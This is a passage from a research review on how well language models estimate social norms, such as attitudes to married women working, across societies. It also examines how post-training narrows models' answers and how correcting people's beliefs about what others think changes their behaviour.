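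The researchers then changed the question. The main prompt asked the model to imagine people from a society rating a behaviour and to estimate their average. The alternative simply asked how appropriate the behaviour was in that society. They compared the two on 30 of the scenarios:

| Model | Compression: predicting ratings | Compression: asked directly | Correlation: predicting ratings | Correlation: asked directly |
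|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The direct question gave slightly larger differences between societies and usually slightly better correlations, but it didn't fix either problem. The comparison can't show whether a direct question produces the shared code and a prediction produces people's own opinions, because the researchers scored both answers against the same mixed ratings.

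Prompting in local languages helped modestly in the 16 societies where Eriksson and colleagues tried it. But respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had taken the same Arabic version of the survey, and no model reproduced the differences between those two countries in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, then the United States.

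The models also had trouble estimating change over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them what ratings people would have given twenty years earlier, then compared the implied changes with those measured between two surveys. When they excluded listening to music on headphones, which has become much more common, only Gemini's estimates clearly correlated with the measured changes (r = 0.35). A developer therefore can't easily use a model to find out whether a norm is out of date.

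About 70% of the survey's participants were students, but the correlation hardly improved when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students. The high share of students in the sample is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors.

### When a preference conflicts with a norm

So far the models only had to describe a society, but an assistant may also have to advise someone who doesn't want to do what is expected. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces a test for this called PACT. In one scenario, guests at a meal in India are expected to wait for the host, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. The customs come from NORMAD and a collection based on Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the preferences.

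There is no correct answer, so the results show which answers the models tend to give. With a prompt that gave only the scenario, GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference in 36% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 33% and Mistral 7B in almost none. Some differences depended on the source of the scenarios. DeepSeek's 7B model allowed the preference in 24% of those based on Wikipedia but only 2% of those based on NORMAD.

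The models were generally more permissive when host and guest both preferred to ignore the custom. They also let people follow their preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in most of Asia and the Middle East. They gave visitors from other countries more leeway than locals. Many hosts would treat a foreigner the same way, but if a local woman asks whether she may ignore a custom she dislikes, a model could unfairly hold her to it because of where she lives.

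Borah and colleagues also asked the models and 200 people in five countries what they would personally do in the same scenarios, and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The first question is closer to measuring intended behaviour than personal approval, because someone can approve of starting early and still wait out of politeness. The second measures perceived approval.

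| | Would choose the personal option | Say most people would find it appropriate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 points |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 points |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 points |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 points |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 points |
| Average of six models | 32.6% | 15.3% | +17.2 points |

The models separated the two questions more sharply than people in any of the five countries did. They also predicted less acceptance of the personal option by others than participants in any of these countries did. An assistant that answered like this would exaggerate how much disapproval a user faces. Telling the models to take on a participant's country, age and gender left the difference at about 18 points.

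The average combines models with very different results. GPT-5.4-mini chose the personal option for itself in 14% of cases and said others would accept it in 10%. Mistral's figures were 43% and 9%.

These results call for caution because the models' answers can depend on the order of the options. The researchers checked this by showing the models the same scenarios with the two options swapped. When asked what it would do, the small model OLMo followed the custom 42% of the time if that option came first and 88% of the time if it came second. That 46-point shift is much larger than the 17-point difference between the two questions. Llama's answers to this question barely changed, but its answers about what others would find appropriate moved by 13 points. The researchers randomised the order in their main benchmark, so position doesn't favour one option overall, but it still adds noise to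 each model's answers.

The models were also bad at recognising when people disagree. Borah and colleagues had each model answer as different people and measured whether its answers varied more on the scenarios that divided participants. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. A model could therefore pick the majority's choice without warning a user that many of her neighbours disagree.

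### What is likely and what should happen

A prediction about conduct can also be confused with a judgement about what is right. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, criminal justice and other decisions. Each involves two people with identical qualifications who differ in characteristics such as race, gender or social class. One prompt asks what is likely to happen to them, and another asks what should happen.

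In one scenario, two applicants who differ only in race compete for one interview for a technician job. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white applicant would probably be picked, citing documented discrimination. When asked who should be picked, it chose the other applicant. GPT-5.5 treated the two equally in answer to both questions.

The researchers measure how far a model keeps the questions apart by comparing how often it treats the two people equally:

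separation = share of equal answers about what should happen − share of equal answers about what is likely

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, +0.55. It treated the two people equally in 79% of its answers about what should happen and in about 24% of its answers about what was likely. Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52, which is not reliably different from Sonnet's score. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, the lowest of the six models.

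GPT-5.5's score was negative because, in hiring and housing, the prompt about what should happen included an instruction to select one candidate, while the prompt about what was likely did not. Without that instruction, its score rose to +0.02. It still hardly distinguished the two questions, because it almost always answered both by treating the candidates equally. Where the candidates differed in race, it predicted different outcomes only 2% of the time, compared with 82% for Opus.

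Predicting equal chances may be reasonable caution, and Bhargava and colleagues did not check the predictions against real decisions. But suppose the user in the invented country asks whether an employer is likely to choose her over an equally qualified unmarried applicant. If employers there often turn married women away, "you have the same chance" describes how they ought to behave but is a poor prediction. She might not find that out until she had given up another offer.

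The models' answers change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. In a simplified version of the prompt, removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" changed a model's average score by up to 0.46 and altered the ranking. When forced to pick one of two identical candidates, all six models favoured whichever came first. In the hiring choices, the researchers had always listed the privileged candidate first, and Sonnet seemed to favour that candidate. When the results were averaged over both orders, all six models leaned towards the disadvantaged candidate.

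Asking a model what should happen isn't the same as asking what people approve of either, because the question doesn't specify whose judgment to give. A model might distinguish what is likely from what is right very well and still be unable to identify what most people in a country think is right.

### All four measures at once

None of these six papers puts all four measures to the same model on the same items. Borah and colleagues come closest, with intended behaviour and perceived approval. The comparison matters because a model can look fairly accurate on each measure and still fail to distinguish them. Suppose a model gave these answers about the invented country:

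| Measure | True figure | Model's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal approval | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Perceived approval | 45% | 62% | 17 points |
| Perceived practice | 20% | 31% | 11 points |
| Actual behaviour | 30% | 33% | 3 points |

The average error is about 11 points, which is within the range Powdthavee and Geiger found. But the model's estimates of personal and perceived approval are only 6 points apart, when the true difference is 35. From its answers, the user would conclude that most people approve and that most people know it. She would not understand why her mother-in-law, who privately approves, is so worried about the neighbours.

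So a good test would score the differences between a model's answers as well as the answers themselves:

share of the gap recovered = (model's figure for personal approval − model's figure for perceived approval) / true perception gap

Here that is 6/35, or about 17%. The researchers should ask each question in a separate conversation, in several wordings and with the options in different orders, because these details changed the results so much in the studies above. They should also ask the questions with and without the true approval figure in the prompt, to see whether the model's estimate of perceived approval moves towards that figure.

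People underestimated support for women's freedom to work in every country that Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed, so a model could predict perceived support well by subtracting 20 points from actual support everywhere. Affirmative action is a harder test because the model would also have to predict whether people underestimate or overestimate support.

Much of the human data already exists. The 60-country survey has personal approval, perceived approval and employment for the same places, though not people's guesses about how many women work. The World Bank's telephone survey in Egypt covers all four measures, but personal and perceived approval are mostly too close there to test whether a model distinguishes them.

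## What training on each target does to a model

The studies in the previous section changed only the prompt. A developer can also train the model on data about one of the four measures. The model she starts with has usually already gone through post-training, which rewards answers that raters approve of and affects how well the model predicts people.

### Base models against post-trained ones

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and they ranged from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, for example, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round. In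 the persuasion game, a seller who knew whether a product was good sent the buyer a message about it, and the buyer decided whether to buy.

For each decision, the researchers gave each version of a model the rules and history of the game and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. They checked which version's probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did. They also ran the comparison on one-shot games and on choices between two lotteries.

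| Decisions | Base version better | Post-trained version better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the games with several rounds, base versions predicted people better than post-trained versions in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. There were 480 possible comparisons, but the researchers dropped pairs in which neither version predicted people reasonably well or either gave too much probability to words that weren't choices. Different cut-offs for dropping pairs gave the same overall result. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained versions, which then did better in 3 bargaining and negotiation comparisons and worse in 105.

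The base versions' advantage depended on the players having a history. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained versions won 61 to 32, but from the second round on, base versions won 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by what post-training rewards. Raters like cooperative and fair replies, but people in long games bluff, hold grudges and retaliate. In theory, a common form of reward-based training changes a model's probabilities like this:

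new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its old probabilities. Suppose a player has just received an insulting offer, and a base model correctly gives her a 60% chance of rejecting the next one. If the reward is 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, and β is 0.5, the odds of accepting become 0.4 × e² to 0.6, or about 5 to 1. The post-trained model would then give her an 83% chance of accepting, although most players in her position would refuse.

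In one-shot games and lotteries, people have no grudges to act on and follow theory more closely. Their choices in the one-shot games correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with this equilibrium than base models' predictions did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average). These games are also common in textbooks, so post-training may partly reinforce the textbook answer. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that models predict more rational behaviour than people show.

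In this explanation, "normative" means both what raters approve of and the equilibrium of a game. These differ in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where raters approve of cooperation but the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. Post-trained models predicted people better in those games too, by 57 to 14, which a lean towards cooperation doesn't obviously explain. The result for repeated games is more secure than the explanation. That result matters for the user in the invented country because her in-laws remember how she and her husband behaved last year and will react to that as well as to the job.

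### Drifting towards the ideal

A simpler experiment suggests that models also mix up how things are with how they should be when the subject is everyday habits. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 separately for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. They did the same for other topics, 36 of which gave usable answers, and measured the drift of the spontaneous answer, or sample, as

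α = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. Dividing α by the distance between the average and the ideal puts all topics on one scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is the ideal. With GPT-4 set to choose its most likely answer, the average for television was 3.5 hours, the ideal was 2 and the sample was 2.5. So α = 3.5 − 2.5 = 1, and the scaled value is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which means the sample was two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal.

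GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal's side of the average for 24 of the 36 topics, but this count is weak evidence because GPT-4 gave a number near 3 for many topics regardless of the question. Its sample for calories eaten in a day was 3.7, which counts as a drift towards the ideal of 2,000 because the average was 2,400. The ideal was zero for 19 topics, including lies told in a week, so an answer of 3 on these topics counted as drift whenever the average was higher than 3.

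A second experiment avoids the problem by using an invented hobby called "glubbing". Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hours 100 people spent on it, about 45 on average, with a grade for each. Some prompts described glubbing as healthy and gave long hours the best grades, while others did the reverse. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both cases, but its spontaneous answers shifted towards the hours with better grades. An assistant with this bias could understate how often people do things they disapprove of. But the researchers didn't test a base model, so post-training may not be the cause.

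### Describing opinion without reproducing it

Post-training also makes a model's answers less varied. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number between 1 and 100, and 78% of its answers were 42. When they told it not to pick 42, its most common answer became 37. They also asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 conversations, even though it gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution.

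This is a problem for researchers who estimate public opinion by having a model play many survey respondents and counting the answers. Jang and colleagues did this with 100 questions from American opinion surveys and 100 invented respondents, each given a combination of age, sex, race, education, income and party found in the real sample. They also picked 100 pairs of a respondent and a question and asked GPT-4o each one 50 times. In 57 of the pairs, it gave the same answer every time. The counted answers were on average 0.46 away from the real distributions, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When GPT-4o was asked directly for the percentages, the distance fell to 0.22.

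If a developer asked a model 100 times to answer as a citizen of the invented country, it might output "acceptable" every time. She might conclude that the model hadn't learned that a fifth of the population disapproves of working wives, even though it would have given that figure if she had asked for a percentage.

The variety shrinks with each stage of post-training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They may then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OLMo-2's developers released a version of the model after each stage, so Jang and colleagues could test every version on five simple distributions. The average distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32,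 0.41 and 0.44 with each successive stage.

They found a similar decline in three other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of these, Mistral 7B, was trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human ratings, according to its makers. So rewarding approved answers can't be the only cause. Imitating one good answer to each question may be enough to make a model settle on one answer.

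### Training on attitude surveys

A developer who trains a post-trained model on the World Values Survey therefore starts with one that already gives narrow answers. *From Surveys to Narratives* tested whether such training at least makes a model's behaviour fit the right culture. The researchers trained ten versions of each of three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one version per culture. They then had every version judge whether social-media posts and other texts from each culture were offensive, using 68,607 texts that people had already labelled.

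If the training had taught the models about particular cultures, the Korean version should be the best judge of Korean texts. The researchers measured this with a score called C-DIST:

C-DIST = (1/n) × Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

Here n is the number of cultures and Mⱼᵢ is the accuracy of the version trained on culture j when tested on texts from culture i. For each culture, the formula divides the score of its own version by the best score any version achieved on that culture's texts, then averages the results. Suppose there were only two cultures. On Korean texts, the Korean version scores 40 and the Turkish version 50. On Turkish texts, the Turkish version scores 30 and the Korean version 20. C-DIST is then (40/50 + 30/30)/2 = 0.9.

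The table gives C-DIST and, after the slash, average accuracy on the offensiveness test (an F1 score out of 100).

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.76 / 29.6 | 0.81 / 39.2 | 0.92 / 48.1 |
| NORMAD | 0.85 / 38.4 | 0.79 / 37.1 | 0.91 / 48.3 |
| WVS and NORMAD | 0.89 / 40.9 | 0.83 / 40.0 | 0.94 / 47.7 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 / 31.2 | 0.80 / 37.3 | 0.90 / 46.0 |
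| All three | 0.76 / 38.2 | 0.73 / 37.9 | 0.86 / 44.1 |

Adding NORMAD's etiquette stories to the WVS data raised C-DIST in all three models, but only by 0.02 in Gemma and Qwen. Accuracy clearly improved only in Llama. When the researchers also added Wikipedia articles about each culture, C-DIST fell to the WVS-only level or below.

A flaw in C-DIST makes the high scores hard to interpret. If all ten versions of a model were identical, each would tie for the best score on every culture, and C-DIST would be a perfect 1. Qwen's 0.92 after WVS training could therefore mean that its versions had learned their own cultures, or that training had hardly changed them.

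Even Llama's improvement doesn't show that NORMAD has the better target. WVS items mostly measure personal approval and NORMAD's labels are closest to perceived approval, but NORMAD also uses stories instead of general questions. Either difference could have caused the improvement. To separate them, a developer could write one set of stories about married women in the invented country taking jobs and label it twice, as "acceptable" based on personal approval and as "not acceptable" based on perceived approval. If the developer trained one model on each set of labels, any difference between the models would come from the target.

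### Losing the range of opinion

Training on survey answers can make a model more accurate about individuals while making its picture of a country less accurate. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models profiles of real WVS respondents. Each was about 60 words long and covered age, sex, country, religion and general outlook. The models had to predict how that person had answered a question. The test had 10,000 such predictions, covering six questions and 12 countries, and Ziaei measured how much of the variety in people's answers a model kept:

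spread kept = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A value of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the model gave everyone the same answer. Ziaei followed one 70-billion-parameter model from its base version, Llama 3.1, through another team's post-training, then trained it further with DPO on answers to 15 other WVS questions.

| Version | Correct predictions | Spread kept, five Western countries | Spread kept, seven other countries |
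|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After WVS training | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed much of the spread and hardly improved accuracy. It also created a gap between Western and other countries that the base model didn't have. Training on the World Values Survey (WVS) raised accuracy by eight points but reduced the spread again. The final model kept 87% of the spread in Britain and 11% in Nigeria.

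The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always gave each question's most common answer would be right 52.6% of the time. WVS training brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one, reducing the distance from 0.69 to 0.55. The base model was slightly closer, at 0.52, even though its answers varied too much.

Any model that gives its best guess for each person will lose some of the spread in people's answers. If two women have identical profiles but one answers 2 and the other 8, the model must predict the same answer for both. Ziaei estimates that the best possible model using only these profiles would keep about 31% of the spread on average. The WVS-trained model kept less than that in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it failed to capture differences in those countries that the profiles contained.

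Rewarding a model for giving common answers narrowed the spread of its answers further. Ziaei trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward equal to the share of people in the country who gave the same answer. In the invented country, a model that answered "acceptable" 80% of the time and "not acceptable" 20% of the time would earn an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. One that always answered "acceptable" would earn 0.80, so the training favours always giving the most common answer. The spread that Qwen kept fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

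One of the six test questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The WVS-trained 70-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o both predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the survey included it, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. An assistant should say "never" to a man who asks whether he may beat his wife, but that is a poor answer for a Kenyan charity that wants to know how many people still need persuading. Training on personal approval didn't teach the model people's actual views on this question, perhaps because post-training had already taught it which views they ought to hold.

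Developers can't easily restore the lost spread afterwards. Making the model's choice of words more random hardly changed it. Passing 5% of the questions to a smaller model without WVS training raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 overall, but only to 0.36 in Nigeria. The test had only six questions, so the exact figures could easily change, but the decline after supervised fine-tuning fits what Jang and colleagues found with different models and tasks.

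### From survey ratings to choices

Survey training would be more useful if it also changed how a model handles situations the survey doesn't mention. Nie, Mai and colleagues tested whether it does in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten values. One of the statements for achievement described a person who aims high and works hard to get there. For each value, they trained a version of each model to rate that value's statements 1 out of 6, the lowest rating, and all other statements as before.

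The training lowered the models' ratings of the chosen value by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points on statements they hadn't seen. The researchers then used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who had just got out of debt refused to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A person who values security would probably side with the poster, so a model trained to rate security low should become more likely to blame the poster. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the expected verdict, and two people who checked a sample mostly found the labels reasonable.

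The researchers measured the effect as

gain = change in P(expected verdict) − change in P(opposite verdict) + ½ × change in P(remaining verdict)

If the probability of blaming the poster rose from 30% to 45%, the probability of siding with the poster fell from 60% to 45%, and a neutral verdict stayed at 10%, the gain would be 15 + 15 + 0 = 30 points.

| Value trained down | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
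|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Five values had reliable gains in all three models. Conformity had no reliable gain in any of them, although the models had learned to rate it low. This is discouraging for developers who want a model to respect local expectations, because conformity is one of the values most closely tied to following norms.

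Nie and colleagues suspected the wording of the conformity statements, because about three-quarters of them contained words such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", which describe restraint more than action. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the statements in more active language, the gains became positive in all three models, at 2.0 to 3.6 points. Rewriting other values' statements in more passive language had the opposite effect. In Qwen, the gain for universalism fell from 14.6 to −11.8. The value and the ratings stayed the same in both cases. If wording alone can reverse the effect of training, a comparison between WVS questions and NORMAD stories is weak evidence of which target is better.

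They also tried some of the models in text-based adventure games that award points for reaching goals. Training the models to value achievement less lowered all three models' scores by 3 to 10 points. Training them to value power less had mixed effects, perhaps because the statements about power concerned status and wealth, while the games recorded a wider range of power-seeking.

These experiments show that ratings can affect a model's choices, but a real population's answers might not have the same effect, since the researchers set the target ratings themselves instead of taking them from a survey. Judging a stranger's quarrel is also closer to giving an opinion than to acting on one.

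### Stated values and chosen actions

Even without special training, a model's stated values can be a poor guide to its choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models from 2024 and 2025 a standard questionnaire on ten values. The models then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts, where each action expressed a different value. The models' stated and chosen values correlated at only 0.32. The correlation was 0.41 for 47 Americans who did a shorter version, so the models were slightly less consistent than people.

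The models differed from people much more in their uniformity. Any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or higher, whether the developers were American or Chinese. Correlations between pairs of Americans ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices also correlated almost perfectly with the Americans' average (0.99). A developer who compared only averages would think the models represented Americans very well, even though the models reproduced almost none of the disagreement among Americans.

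Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared how well models' stated values matched their chosen actions across countries. They asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in settings such as health care in Nigeria, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. They measured the match with an F1 score, where 1 means the two answers always agree. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18. Several models did worse in African and Asian settings. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda.

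These scores make the mismatch look larger than it is. The models usually agreed with the values, and the F1 score leaves out cases where a model both agreed with a value and chose the matching action. GPT-4o-mini's answer about a value conflicted with its choice of action in only about 15% of cases. In both studies, the models chose from actions written by language models, so neither study shows what a model does when it carries out a task.

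People's survey answers don't always match their choices in such scenarios either. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turns the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into dilemmas. Among 65 Vietnamese respondents, direct answers to six of the ten questions predicted choices in the corresponding dilemmas. A developer who replaces survey questions with more realistic scenarios may therefore change what she measures.

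They also found that values are hard to adjust separately. They shifted three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters along one axis of the map by altering the models' internal activity instead of retraining them. The models also moved along the other axis, on average 72% to 81% as far. The two axes are correlated in human data too (0.47 between countries), so this may partly reflect how values go together in real societies. The linked movement would still be a problem for a developer who wanted to correct a model's answers about religion without changing its answers about trust.

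### Training on behavioural records

Records of what people do could avoid some of the problems with stated values. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built ALPHA50M, a set of 50 million training examples, from Meta's public records of about 1.5 million advertisements shown in the United States on its platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram. The records list how each advertisement's audience was divided by state, age and sex. In some examples, the model had to predict which group an advertisement had reached most. In others, it had to write an advertisement for a given group or adapt one to a new audience.

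Large groups see more advertisements because they are large, so the researchers compared each group's share of the audience with its share of the population. If women aged 25 to 34 make up 7% of the population but 21% of the audience for a job-training course, they are over-represented by a factor of three.

That could mean that these women are unusually interested in the course, or that the advertiser paid to reach them. The researchers didn't correct for such targeting, so ALPHA50M combines people's behaviour with advertisers' beliefs about who will respond. Still, the records contain information about opinion. States with similar audiences tended to give similar answers in opinion surveys (a correlation of 0.87), as did groups of similar age and sex (0.65).

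Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained four Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on several benchmarks. All the models had already gone through ordinary post-training. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after the new training:

| Model size | American opinion surveys | Opinion surveys in many countries | Judgements by Indian annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 83.6 → 85.2 | 83.6 → 86.7 | 39.5 → 43.9 |
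| 8 billion | 83.9 → 85.2 | 87.0 → 88.3 | 39.5 → 43.4 |
| 13 billion | 81.2 → 85.8 | 84.0 → 87.3 | 61.7 → 66.4 |
| 70 billion | 85.1 → 86.7 | 83.6 → 86.3 | 68.9 → 73.7 |

The gains are small but consistent, and they extend to countries where the advertisements didn't run. The American scores also improved on surveys conducted after the original models' training data ended, so the models can't just have memorised the results. But the 8-billion-parameter model scored exactly the same as before on descriptions of cultural practices from *CultureBank*.

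The first two benchmarks compare a model's answers with opinions that people gave to interviewers, and the third with annotators' judgements about cultural norms. The results therefore suggest that advertising records can help a model predict what people say they think, but they don't show whether it can predict what people do, such as how many married women in each state have a job.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from behaviour. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mixed in ordinary chat data and a separate set of behavioural data, and the advertisements contain a lot of text about American life. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples of a single task raised its score on the American surveys from 81.2 to as much as 84.8, compared with 85.8 for the full training set. So most of the improvement on that test was possible without 50 million records. Training another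 copy on the same advertisements with the audiences shuffled at random would show how much the behavioural records add, because the text and format would stay the same.

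## What happens when people act on the model's answers

People who ask a model about their own society may act on its answer. In the invented country, 80% of people approve of wives working, but on average they guess that only 45% do. An assistant that tells users "opinion leans slightly against it" could reinforce that mistake, while one that reports the 80% could correct it. A truthful answer can also do harm. If an assistant says that most people in a town pay bribes, someone who was hesitating may decide to pay one too.

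Researchers tested versions of all three predictions on people before chatbots were common, using charts, notes on front doors and signs in a park.

### Telling Saudi men what other men think

The experiment closest to the invented country took place in Riyadh in 2017. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in groups of about 30. The men in each group came from the same area, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63% of the others in their group would agree.

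The researchers then showed a random half of the men how many in their session had agreed. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Of the men who had seen the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who hadn't. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to 34%. Among those who had guessed too high, the rate fell from 31% to 28%, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the figure worked by correcting beliefs, although the difference in its effect on the two groups was not statistically reliable.

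Giving up $5 is a small commitment, so the researchers phoned the men three to five months later and analysed answers from 381 of them:

| What the husband reported | Not shown the figure | Shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
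| Average guess at support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% |

Every difference except the one in employment was statistically reliable. The study was too small to detect a modest rise in employment, so it doesn't rule one out.

The same researchers also tried informing women directly. A survey company contacted about 300 women who were interested in interviewing people by phone from home. It offered them a one-day job in shopping malls instead, with 20% more pay and transport covered. It told a random group that 82% of young married Saudi men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for work there from 15% to 26%. The message was only a few sentences long, and an assistant that followed personal approval would say much the same.

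### How far corrections change behaviour

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers on what people believe about others. Many of those papers tested a way to correct mistaken beliefs. In all but one of the comparable studies, the correction moved beliefs in the intended direction. In about 40%, it moved them at least halfway to the truth.

Behaviour changed less. To compare studies, Bursztyn and Yang use the persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people a message won over among those who would not have acted without it:

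persuasion rate = 100 × (y₁ − y₀) / [(e₁ − e₀) × (1 − y₀)]

Here y₁ and y₀ are the shares of the informed and uninformed groups who act, and e₁ and e₀ are the shares who received the message. In Riyadh, everyone in the informed group and nobody in the uninformed group saw the figure, so the rate for sign-ups is 100 × (0.320 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235), or about 11%. The rate is also about 11% for job applications months later, but only about 2% for employment.

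Across the studies, persuasion rates ranged from 0% to 50%, and about a third were above 10%. Most of those high rates came from studies that measured behaviour immediately after the correction. Many studies that measured it later found effects close to zero. The delay may not explain the difference, because few studies measured behaviour at both times, and those that measured it later were more often about politics.

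Bursztyn and Yang suggest that a person whose belief is corrected can also turn to another belief that supports the same behaviour. Someone who learns that immigrants commit fewer crimes than he thought can still object that they take people's jobs. Beliefs about women's work may be similar. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns on questions about effects on the family. So a husband in the invented country might accept that 80% of people approve of working wives and still expect those people to pity his children.

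Corrections can also reach people who cannot act on them. In *Norms Behind Closed Doors*, Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2026) studied 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá. Nearly all supported mothers working but underestimated how many others did. Personalised feedback on local attitudes to working mothers made men 9 percentage points more likely to put their wives forward for a career course instead of themselves, while women's choices changed little. One or two months later, women who had received the feedback reported searching harder for work, but the effects were concentrated among women already active in the labour market. Participants' own attitudes hardly changed.

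When people already judge each other's views fairly accurately, there is little to correct. Powdthavee and Geiger describe the evidence on correcting beliefs about climate action as mixed, with the best results where perception gaps are large. In Egypt, people underestimate support for women's work by only 7 points. Yet in a note on a household survey there, Allen, Gilligan and colleagues (2026) report that norms casting men as breadwinners and women as carers may keep women out of work even when opportunities exist. An assistant that told Egyptian users the true level of support would leave most of that problem in place.

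A much larger trial, now in progress, may settle whether corrections raise employment. It covers 25,000 married couples in India and gives men correct information, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

### Telling people what others do

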